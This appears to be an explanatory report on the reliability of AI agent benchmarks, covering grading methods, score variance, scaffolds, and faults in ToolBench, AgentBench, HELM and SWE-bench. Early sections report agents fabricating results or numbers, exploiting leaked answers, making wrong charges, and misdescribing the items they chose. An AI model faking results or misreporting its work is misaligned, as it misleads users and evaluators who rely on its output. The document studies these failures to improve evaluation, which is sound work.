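Kapoor and colleagues also searched their agents' logs for problems, using a tool called Docent in which a language model checks each log against written criteria. The main analysis covered 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks.

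Some agents took shortcuts. On CORE-Bench, an agent is supposed to run the code behind a research paper and report the results. When o4-mini could not run the code, it guessed results from what it already knew, and DeepSeek V3 put made-up numbers into the code. On AssistantBench, whose questions require web searches, agents found the correct answer eight times in the benchmark's own data or in a paper that contained it. They did not always use the answer, so not all eight instances were cheating.

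The logs also show why some tasks scored zero. In more than 60% of the failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction, for example by giving text where the task required a number. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle that was not its fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The agent might have failed these tasks anyway, and the researchers did not rerun them with the obstacles removed.

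A score of zero also doesn't show whether the agent did serious damage. In airline tasks from tau-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. An agent that declined to book anything would have charged the customer nothing and also scored zero.

Those airline runs also had a flaw, which Kapoor and colleagues found only by reading the logs. The scaffold, taken from tau-bench's official code, gave the agent worked examples that included tasks from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on the runs and had to discard the scores. The leak makes the success rates meaningless, but the wrong charges still show what an agent can do during a task that scores zero.

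### The right choice with the wrong description

An agent can also do exactly what the user wanted and then describe it wrongly. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied agents that choose one item from several and make claims about it that their evidence doesn't support. Suppose a user asks for a waterproof jacket with a two-year warranty, and the agent picks the right one. It could then misdescribe the jacket in three ways:

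- It gives the weight of a different jacket that it looked at earlier.
- It says the jacket has a two-year warranty because the user asked for one, although the product page doesn't mention a warranty.
- It gives a price of $80 when the page said $95, and the $80 came neither from another jacket nor from the user.

A grader that checks only which jacket the agent picked will miss all of these.

The researchers tested four open models on shopping tasks and on airline, telecom and retail tasks from a later version of tau-bench. The error occurred in all 16 combinations of model and domain. In the customer-service domains, it affected between 0% and 32.0% of correctly completed runs, with the highest rate for Mixtral on airline tasks. Qwen3-32B had a rate of 17.1% on telecom tasks, but it completed only 4.1% of them, so that figure rests on few runs.

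Rates were higher in shopping, at 29.6–55.6% of correct runs, but Zhu, Guo and Dong had enriched that sample with cases of the error, so these rates are not typical. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and better models may make the error less often.

### The case for grading only results

A designer who prescribes steps has to foresee every good way to do the task. If an egg is already on the kitchen counter, for example, an agent doesn't need to open the fridge, and a subgoal that requires it would penalise a sensible shortcut. Ma and colleagues avoided this by editing about 5% of their problems so that each had only one valid sequence of subgoals. This makes the scores fairer but removes some of the variety of real tasks. ToolSandbox allows more routes, but according to its paper, writing the milestones takes many rounds of work and deep knowledge of the tools.

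Graders that check only the result can also reject good work that nobody foresaw. In one tau-bench conversation that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 refused, then offered a new booking for $186. The grader required an unchanged database, so making this legitimate booking would have lowered the score from 1 to 0. GPT-5 kept its 1 only because the simulated customer confirmed the booking and ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking.

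The other objection is that process measures often depend on a judging model, which can misread a trajectory. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that GPT-5 had flagged in the airline tasks and agreed with 94–95% of them. The false alarms included an explicit refusal by an agent that GPT-5 mistook for an approval, and a correct transfer to a human that it counted as a violation. They separately checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts, mostly on whether the agent had said something false or ignored the user, and confirmed 89.3%.

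Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged trajectories on each of three benchmarks and found that 87–100% of the flags were right. These checks don't measure how many faults the judges missed, which is harder to do because someone would have to read the long trajectories that the judges didn't flag.

Errors also add up when a success has to pass several checks. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of clean attempts, and the errors are independent, about 11% of clean attempts will be marked as failures. A stricter score can therefore fall even when agents have done nothing wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the grader's input, criteria and decision along with the agent's answer, so others can check the verdict.

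### Which kind of grading to use

Grading only the result is the better choice when the grader can check everything the user cares about and the agent can't do harm along the way. For example, if an agent fixes a bug in an isolated copy of a project and the tests are thorough, it doesn't matter in what order the agent opened the files, and prescribing an order could penalise a better method.

A benchmark has to score the process too when following a rule is part of the job, for example when the agent must check identity or get consent for a payment. The process also matters when an action is hard to undo, or when the user will rely on what the agent says. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that their flight is at 5 pm, the customer has a problem even though the booking is correct.

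In these cases, forbidding a few events usually works better than listing every required step. The rule "Never issue a refund before checking the customer's identity" prohibits the dangerous behaviour and leaves the agent free to do the rest its own way. A program can often enforce such a rule by checking the order of the tool calls, which avoids the errors of a judging model. Checking whether the agent described a policy correctly is harder to automate, so it's worth having a person read a sample of the judging model's verdicts.

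Rabanser and colleagues measure how similar an agent's trajectories are from one run to the next by comparing which actions the agent takes and in what order. They consider this consistency valuable where people need to audit the process, but less desirable in open-ended creative work, where varied approaches can be good.

Partial credit is mainly useful to developers, who need to know where an agent gets stuck and whether a new version gets further. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent a task, since an agent that completes eight of the ten steps needed to produce a sales report still leaves them without a report.

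## How much can a single score be trusted?

Most published agent scores come from one attempt at each task. A second attempt can end differently even when the model, the scaffold and the task stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by one agent at a SWE-bench task, which asked for a new method in Django, a program for building websites. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. Then the agent wrote "search for" the relevant code in one attempt and "check" it in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and found the right place.

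The researchers had set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero a model should always choose the most likely one. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences between runs, and these grow with each step an agent takes.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies between repeated runs. They tested three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench's hand-checked subset, running each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9%, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a five-point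 gain. The researchers calculated that detecting a real gain of two points typically takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

### One success or all successes

Repeated attempts also show how dependable an agent is. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these groups of k, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Therefore:

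pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks.

For example, an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has an average success rate of 75%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of its attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every group of four contains a success, and pass@4 is 100%. But only C(6, 4) = 15 groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

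Raising 75% to the fourth power is simpler and gives 32%, but this shortcut makes pass^k too high on average because 75% is only an estimate from eight attempts. Counting groups avoids this problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that the pass@k formula also averages out to the true value over many repeated evaluations. That value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the agent's real chance of success on the task.

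An average score of 75% can describe very different agents. If an agent always solves 75 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 25, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 75%. If another agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at every task, its pass@4 is 100% and its pass^4 is 21%. The first agent is much easier to work with, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

Pass@k suits a user who can try several times and recognise a good result, such as a programmer with thorough tests. A user who can't tell which attempt succeeded won't get the success rate that pass@k measures. Pass^k suits work in which every attempt must succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, and on the paper's shop tasks GPT-4o's score fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

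Which model ranks first can depend on how success is measured. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in unfamiliar codebases, each agent attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

The gap was wider in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.9%, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, 47.5%. These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because they are estimated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. For example, GPT-5.2 has a pass^20 of 11.8%, but it solved 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 attempts.

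### The margin of error

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Suppose its N tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, and an agent that attempts each once succeeds on a share p of them. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the agent's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin is about 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

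More attempts at the same tasks make a score only somewhat more precise. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2's average of 46.3% has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, even after 20 attempts at each task. With one attempt at each, the calculated margin is 4.3 points. Repeated attempts remove most of the luck within each task, but not the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

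Two models can be compared more precisely when they attempt the same tasks, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose that on 500 tasks, model A solves 30 that model B fails, and B solves 20 that A fails. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √(30 + 20), or 14 tasks, so the lead could easily be luck. Readers can do this calculation only if the results for each task are public.

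### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

Average scores on agent benchmarks have risen quickly. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, asked whether agents have become more reliable as well. Their study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
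|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time, by similar steps and at a similar cost? | Five attempts at each task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and small changes? | Tool failures, altered data formats and five rewordings of each instruction |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | The agent rates its own confidence after the task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm results? | GPT-4o reads the trajectory |

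The reliability measures are designed to be separate from accuracy. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five attempts, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

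The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that an earlier check had found free of errors.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. Reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Progress also differed by dimension:

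- **Consistency** improved little. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and they often failed tasks they had solved before.
- **Robustness** to tool failures and changed formats was already high for most models. Rewording the instruction still caused trouble for many, especially on GAIA.
- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their real success rate. On GAIA, however, they did not get better at telling which of their answers were wrong.
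- **Safety** improved, with fewer violations in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% for GPT-5.5 and an overall reliability of 0.89, second among the 15 agents.

Consistency may seem to improve slowly partly because of how the study measures it. Suppose an old model fails a hard task in all five attempts and a new one succeeds in three. The new model is more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task is 0.04, compared with 1 for the old model. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another reason could be that larger models sometimes solve tasks that smaller models always fail.

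*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead measures how often a model solves the tasks it is capable of solving. Newer models were more reliable in this sense on every benchmark tested except HealthBench. The two findings are compatible because newer models succeed more often on tasks they can do, but also take on harder tasks, where their results vary.

The Princeton study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single-run score of 79.5% has a margin of error of more than 15 points. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that reliability may seem to be improving slowly only because accuracy is improving faster. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, agents would be fully reliable in three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going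 from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They argue that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision needs to be right at least 99.9% of the time before the pattern of its failures stops mattering.

### Scaffolds, time and computing power

The choice of scaffold can affect a score far more than chance variation between runs does. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with a minimal scaffold the researchers had written and 34.9% with another scaffold, R2E-Gym. The research group Epoch AI reports smaller differences for stronger models on the same tasks, of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

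A better scaffold can even raise scores enough for a benchmark to be considered solved. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with the Claude Code scaffold than with the one the organisers had used. After also correcting a few grading errors by hand, the organisers declared the benchmark solved on Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard Leaderboard*. The earlier low scores were partly due to the old scaffold and faulty grading.

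A score also depends on the interface used to access the model. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through the company's own interface than through a standard one. Epoch AI recommends using a common scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best agents can do.

Unlike a model answering multiple-choice questions, an agent installs software and runs programs during the test, so its score depends partly on the computing resources it has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands. The company ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's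 recommended resources, even briefly, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

As the limits rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, agents began to solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. On a task that requires fitting a statistical model to data, for example, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it crashes before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the necessary mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model scores higher.

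The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points.

Time limits can have a similar effect, since an agent waiting for a slow server has less time left to work. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times did, but it did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and matched. That seems sensible for coding benchmarks with several hundred tasks. With 50 tasks, a lead would need to be much larger because of sampling error alone.

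### Whether rankings hold on new tasks

Buyers usually care less about the exact score than about which model will do best on their own work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation with new tasks of the same kind. The estimate is a number from 0 to 1, giving the share of the variation relevant to a ranking that reflects lasting differences rather than the circumstances of the test.

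On nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents (a model with a particular scaffold) scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone, which should hold with other scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. A leaderboard that is a good guide to which agent to use can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

More tasks would not solve this. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, even an infinite number would raise the figure for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the scaffolds, and the data include only two. Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks helps more when ranking models on varied work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the figure from 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that about 14 tasks from each would give a fairly reliable ranking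 for around $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

These estimates assume that new tasks resemble the old ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested what happens when the tasks change. Teams worked on agents that maintain industrial equipment. They first competed on 11 public tasks, then on 11 hidden ones about types of equipment they had not seen. All teams used the same model. In one track they improved how the agent planned its work, and in the other how it carried out a plan.

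The rank correlation between the public and hidden tasks was 0.69 for the 20 planning entries and −0.13 for the 13 execution entries, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The leading execution team fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

This is weaker evidence against public rankings than it looks. With 11 tasks, those changes amount to three tasks lost and two gained. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The organisers also took each team's best public entry, which favours entries that got lucky. The planning result is firmer and shows that public rankings carry some information about new tasks, although the average planning score still fell by 11 points.

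Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want to make this kind of check routine. They argue that HELM and later agent benchmarks leave out much of what matters in everyday use, and that an average score does not tell a buyer whether a ranking will carry over. They propose to judge rankings by their predictive validity, the correlation between the ranking on a benchmark and the ranking on tasks outside it. Their three tests get progressively harder:

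1. Rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and check the ranking on the rest.
2. Rank them on every type of task except one, such as hydraulic pumps, and check the ranking on that type.
3. Reword the tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, and check whether the ranking changes.

They would consider their worry unfounded if the correlation reached 0.85 in at least two of these tests, which they have not run yet. Their main evidence is the equipment competition and another group's comparison of six varied agent benchmarks, in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

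Rankings can also change when the tasks stay the same but conditions get worse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models on ordinary tasks and on the same tasks with added hazards. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from an average score of 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place to first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third to eighth.

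Better statistics can recover some of the lost predictive power. When Hardy and colleagues adjusted for differences in scaffolds and tasks, their ranking of models agreed more closely with four benchmarks they had not used. Agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average score. The improvement appeared on all four benchmarks, but its size is uncertain because each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models.

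## Which faults are particular to AgentBench, ToolBench and HELM?

Chance and the choice of scaffold affect scores on every agent benchmark, but ToolBench, AgentBench and HELM also have design faults of their own. ToolBench relies on web services that change or disappear. AgentBench combines eight very different measures into one number. For years, HELM ranked models by a method that could change the order of existing models when a new one was added.

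### ToolBench: services that disappear

Suppose a ToolBench task asks whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, and the agent calls a weather API. If the owner has closed the API since the benchmark came out, the agent gets an error and the user gets no forecast. The same agent might have passed a few months earlier.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, measured how often such calls fail. Some of them had also worked on ToolBench. They had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to ToolBench's APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the benchmark's access key did not authorise them. The researchers also re-ran four agents from the ToolBench paper with the original settings, and all four scored lower. To check that missing APIs can cause such a drop, they switched off up to half of the tools that still worked, and scores fell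 considerably.

ToolEval, the benchmark's grader, adds noise of its own. It asks ChatGPT whether the task can be solved at all and whether the agent's answer solves it. If ChatGPT considers the task unsolvable, the attempt passes whatever the answer. If ChatGPT is unsure, the outcome can be random. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks three times without the search method that lets an agent go back, and three times with it:

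| Average of three runs | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 31 | 60 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 18 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 34.0% | 50.7% |

The pass rate was almost 17 points higher with the search method, but the agent solved hardly any more tasks. The tasks were the same, but the judge called about twice as many of them unsolvable, and each of those counted as a pass.

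Guo and colleagues had three people check the judge, GPT-3.5, on 50 answers and 50 comparisons. It was right on 68% of the answers and 56% of the comparisons, and the second figure is little better than guessing. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 13 points, but even the upper ends of those ranges are below the agreement with humans previously reported for ToolBench.

### What a stable version costs in realism

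StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tasks but answers an agent's calls from three sources, in this order:

1. A cache of about 165,000 saved responses. If an earlier agent made exactly the same call, the new one gets the same response.
2. The real API, if the cache has no match.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, if the real API fails. It makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five saved examples.

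Each new response goes into the cache. When Guo and colleagues again switched off half of the working tools, scores stayed within their normal variation. They also used three models to remove tasks that the APIs could not solve, which left 765 of 1,100. They then made GPT-4 Turbo the judge. It judged 78% of the comparisons correctly, a clear improvement. It correctly judged whether an answer solved the task 74% of the time, which is only three more answers out of every 50 than GPT-3.5 got right.

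Scores may still depend on the version of the judge. In one experiment in the paper, GPT-4 Turbo with the search method scored between 73.2% and 77.3%, ahead of GPT-3.5. In the main results, which used a later version of the judge, GPT-4 Turbo with the same method scored 60.6%, behind GPT-3.5 at 63.0%. Other parts of the set-up may also have changed, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

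The simulator also lets an agent pass by reporting made-up information. If the weather API is down, GPT-4 Turbo invents a plausible forecast for Oslo, and an agent that relays it can succeed. Guo and colleagues consider plausible responses good enough. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent chooses and uses its tools well, but it doesn't test whether the user gets a true answer. Three people who compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs could not reliably tell them apart.

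Newer agents more often make calls that aren't in the cache, and these go to the simulator or the live services instead. The cache covered about 97% of calls by agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, but only 76–91% of calls by newer agents. GPT-4 Turbo is also a commercial service that its owner can change or withdraw.

To remove that dependence, Guo, Cheng and colleagues trained a small open model to simulate the APIs (*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, 2025). They used about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses, some of them synthetic, from more than 7,400 APIs. The model imitates the APIs in its training data well, but others only roughly. Its responses for APIs in the training data scored 74–86 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of how closely two texts match. For successful calls to APIs it had not seen, they scored 35.6, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4o.

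The researchers then compared agents on 158 new tasks for which all the real APIs worked. Scores with the trained simulator closely matched those with the real services. Using GPT-4o as the simulator gave much lower scores, so a simulator without this training can make agents look worse than they are.

Neither kind of simulation reproduces the connection failures of real services. The trained model returns an error if an agent leaves out a required detail, but the researchers removed most other failures from its training data. This affects which skills help an agent score well. In the original ToolBench, the search method raised GPT-4's pass rate by about 14 points. With the trained simulator, GPT-4o scored 32.0% without the method and 30.9% with it. Guo and colleagues think the advantage shrank because fewer APIs fail, so agents have less reason to go back and try another approach. The old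 judge may also have inflated the original advantage.

Researchers still use the stable version, StableToolBench, on which *ParaTool* (2026), for example, tests its method. Yehudai and colleagues place the original ToolBench in an early stage of fairly simple tool tests, and name MCP Atlas and Tool-Decathlon as the current frontier. Recent benchmarks of this kind use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) argues that MCP is more stable than a collection of separate web APIs and also covers work such as editing files on the user's computer.

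### AgentBench: eight measures in one number

AgentBench's overall score is the mean of eight ratios, one for each environment. If s₁ to s₈ are a model's scores and a₁ to a₈ are the averages of the 27 models in the original study, then:

overall score = (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + s₈/a₈) / 8

Dividing by the averages gives a lot of weight to the tasks on which the models of 2023 scored lowest. They averaged 30.7 in web shopping and 3.5 in the lateral thinking puzzles, so one extra point in the puzzles counts as much as almost nine in shopping.

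The puzzles in AgentBench can decide which of two models ranks higher. In Liu and colleagues' results, Anthropic's Claude Instant has an overall score of 1.60 and Google's chat-bison has 1.39, although chat-bison did better in five of the eight environments. In the puzzles, Claude Instant worked out 12.6% of the hidden stories and chat-bison worked out 4.4%. Without the puzzles, chat-bison would lead by 1.41 to 1.31.

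The eight averages are fixed, so testing a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. But the weights still reflect what was difficult in 2023. An agent with 100 points in every environment would score about 10.1 overall, and more than a third of that would come from the puzzles.

Models with similar overall scores can also have very different strengths. Claude 2 scored 2.49 overall and the older Claude 1.3 scored 2.44, but Claude 2 scored 0 on web browsing and Claude 1.3 scored 25. Someone who needs an agent to fill in web forms would do better to use the browsing score than the total.

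Some of the scores also depend heavily on the format of the model's replies. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs across all models ended because a reply broke the required format, and in the card game 38.5% did. Liu and colleagues suggest that models fell back on similar formats from their training data. The database environment checks the format strictly and doesn't allow a retry, so a model could write the right query and score zero for putting it in the wrong kind of block. An agent needs to follow formats to work with software, but ordinary software often returns an error message and lets the user try again.

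Several environments are also small. The card game has 20 test problems, and the puzzles and the household environment have 50 each. GPT-4 succeeded on 39 of the 50 household problems, or 78%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The puzzles have the greatest weight, so luck on those 50 problems has a large effect on the total.

A later version, AgentBench FC, uses function calling, in which the model names a function and its inputs in a fixed structure that software can read. Fewer runs should therefore fail because of how a reply is worded. The leaderboard on Steel.dev reports an average across environments as a percentage, so its scores can't be compared with GPT-4's earlier score of 4.01.

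The top entry there is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B trained with AgentRL, a method from Tsinghua University. It scores 70.4%, ahead of GPT-5. But its developers trained it in AgentBench's environments, and the paper's abstract on Wizwand describes training on five agent tasks. The result shows that a fairly small model can learn these environments very well, but it is little evidence that the model would beat GPT-5 in environments it had not trained in.

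*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) examines a similar question, whether agents trained on recorded trajectories learn the meaning of a task or just the interface. It still uses AgentBench's environments, but with a suitable measure for each, such as the success rate for household chores. Separate measures are sounder than a single ranking because readers can see what the agent did well.

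### HELM: rankings that depend on who takes part

HELM originally ranked models by their mean win rate. In each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over all scenarios:

mean win rate = average over scenarios of (models beaten / other models tested)

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) identifies HELM's way of ranking models as a Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here the models are the candidates and the scenarios are the voters.

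Suppose model A wins one scenario and model B wins the other, so they tie. Then someone adds model C, which comes between A and B in the first scenario and last in the second:

| Model | Accuracy, scenario 1 | Accuracy, scenario 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean win rate without C | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 60 | 71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 81 | 55 | 68 | – | 0.25 |

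A now ranks above B, though neither model has changed. C behaves like a slightly weaker version of A, so a developer could improve a model's rank by also entering a slightly weaker version of it.

*InstructEval* (2023) points out that the method also ignores the size of a win. B's 30-point lead in the second scenario counts no more than A's 2-point lead in the first, even though B is clearly the better model by mean accuracy.

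Mean win rate does resist another kind of manipulation. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place. In HELM's version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, about 14% of the models could reach first place under a plain average if trained on five subjects or fewer. Mean win rate had the highest median resistance in both of the test suites studied. But the calculation keeps the list of models fixed, so it doesn't cover manipulation by adding a weaker sibling model.

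Liang and colleagues argue that no way of combining the results into one ranking can reflect every user's values and circumstances, and that people should choose a model from the detailed results. A hospital, for example, might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for better calibration.

HELM's newer leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic rank models by their mean score, so adding a model no longer changes the order of the rest. But a plain mean has the problem that AgentBench's weights were meant to solve. In the long-document results from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, all models scored between 0.11 and 0.18 on a summary task and between 0.56 and 0.88 on one of the question-answering tasks. Llama 4 Scout scored highest on the summary task but gained almost no advantage in the mean, because the scores on that task differ so little.

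HELM also has a simplified general leaderboard called HELM Lite, a set of safety tests, and versions for images, audio and medicine. None of these has an agent work in an environment while a user responds. One long-document task looks like a conversation, but the model receives the finished transcript and has to repeat part of it, such as the sixth riddle about cars. Stanford CRFM notes that the leaderboard with this task has no tool use or realistic conversations with users. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which does test agents, is a separate project run by Princeton.

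HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still maintain the code, but some tests rely on outside services and may stop working as those services change. The leaderboards remain useful as a record of older models, but they don't cover models released after that date.

HELM's main contribution was to make comparisons fairer and easier to check by using several measures and testing every model under the same conditions. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes an unequal comparison, in which Google tested its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU with a more elaborate prompting method than was used for GPT-4. Gemini scored 90.0% with that method and 83.7% with the ordinary method used for GPT-4.

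HELM also publishes every request it sends to a model and every response, so other researchers can look for errors themselves. A June 2026 correction to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports one such error, a bug that affected the first version of the leaderboard.

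## What did audits of SWE-bench find?

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's unit tests wanted to check one particular change, usually their own, and had no reason to consider other ways of fixing the same bug. When these tests are used to grade agents, they can make agents look worse than they are by rejecting patches that fix the bug, or better than they are by accepting patches that don't.

OpenAI has carried out the largest audits of SWE-bench. It helped clean up the benchmark in 2024, abandoned the cleaned version in February 2026, and withdrew its recommendation of the replacement five months later.

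### From 2,294 tasks to 500

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes why some tasks in the original benchmark were close to impossible. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. Some issues had several reasonable readings, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests could fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the test machine's operating system or Python version.

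In 2024 OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove flawed tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and only 500 were kept. These form SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies later quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

The 500 tasks are mostly small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, according to Brand and Denain. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django. A high score therefore shows that an agent can make small, well-described repairs to popular Python programs.

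Brand and Denain also looked for faulty tasks that earlier checks had missed. In mid-2025, they found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the leaderboard had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Assuming a similar rate among the tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%. Brand and Denain concluded that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were probably invalid, which they considered fairly low.

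### Wrong patches that pass

Their estimate covers only tasks that are too hard, but a task can also be too easy to pass if its tests miss mistakes. For each task, SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their fix. Brand and Denain cite a study by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' full test suites and found that some of the models' patches broke other parts of the program.

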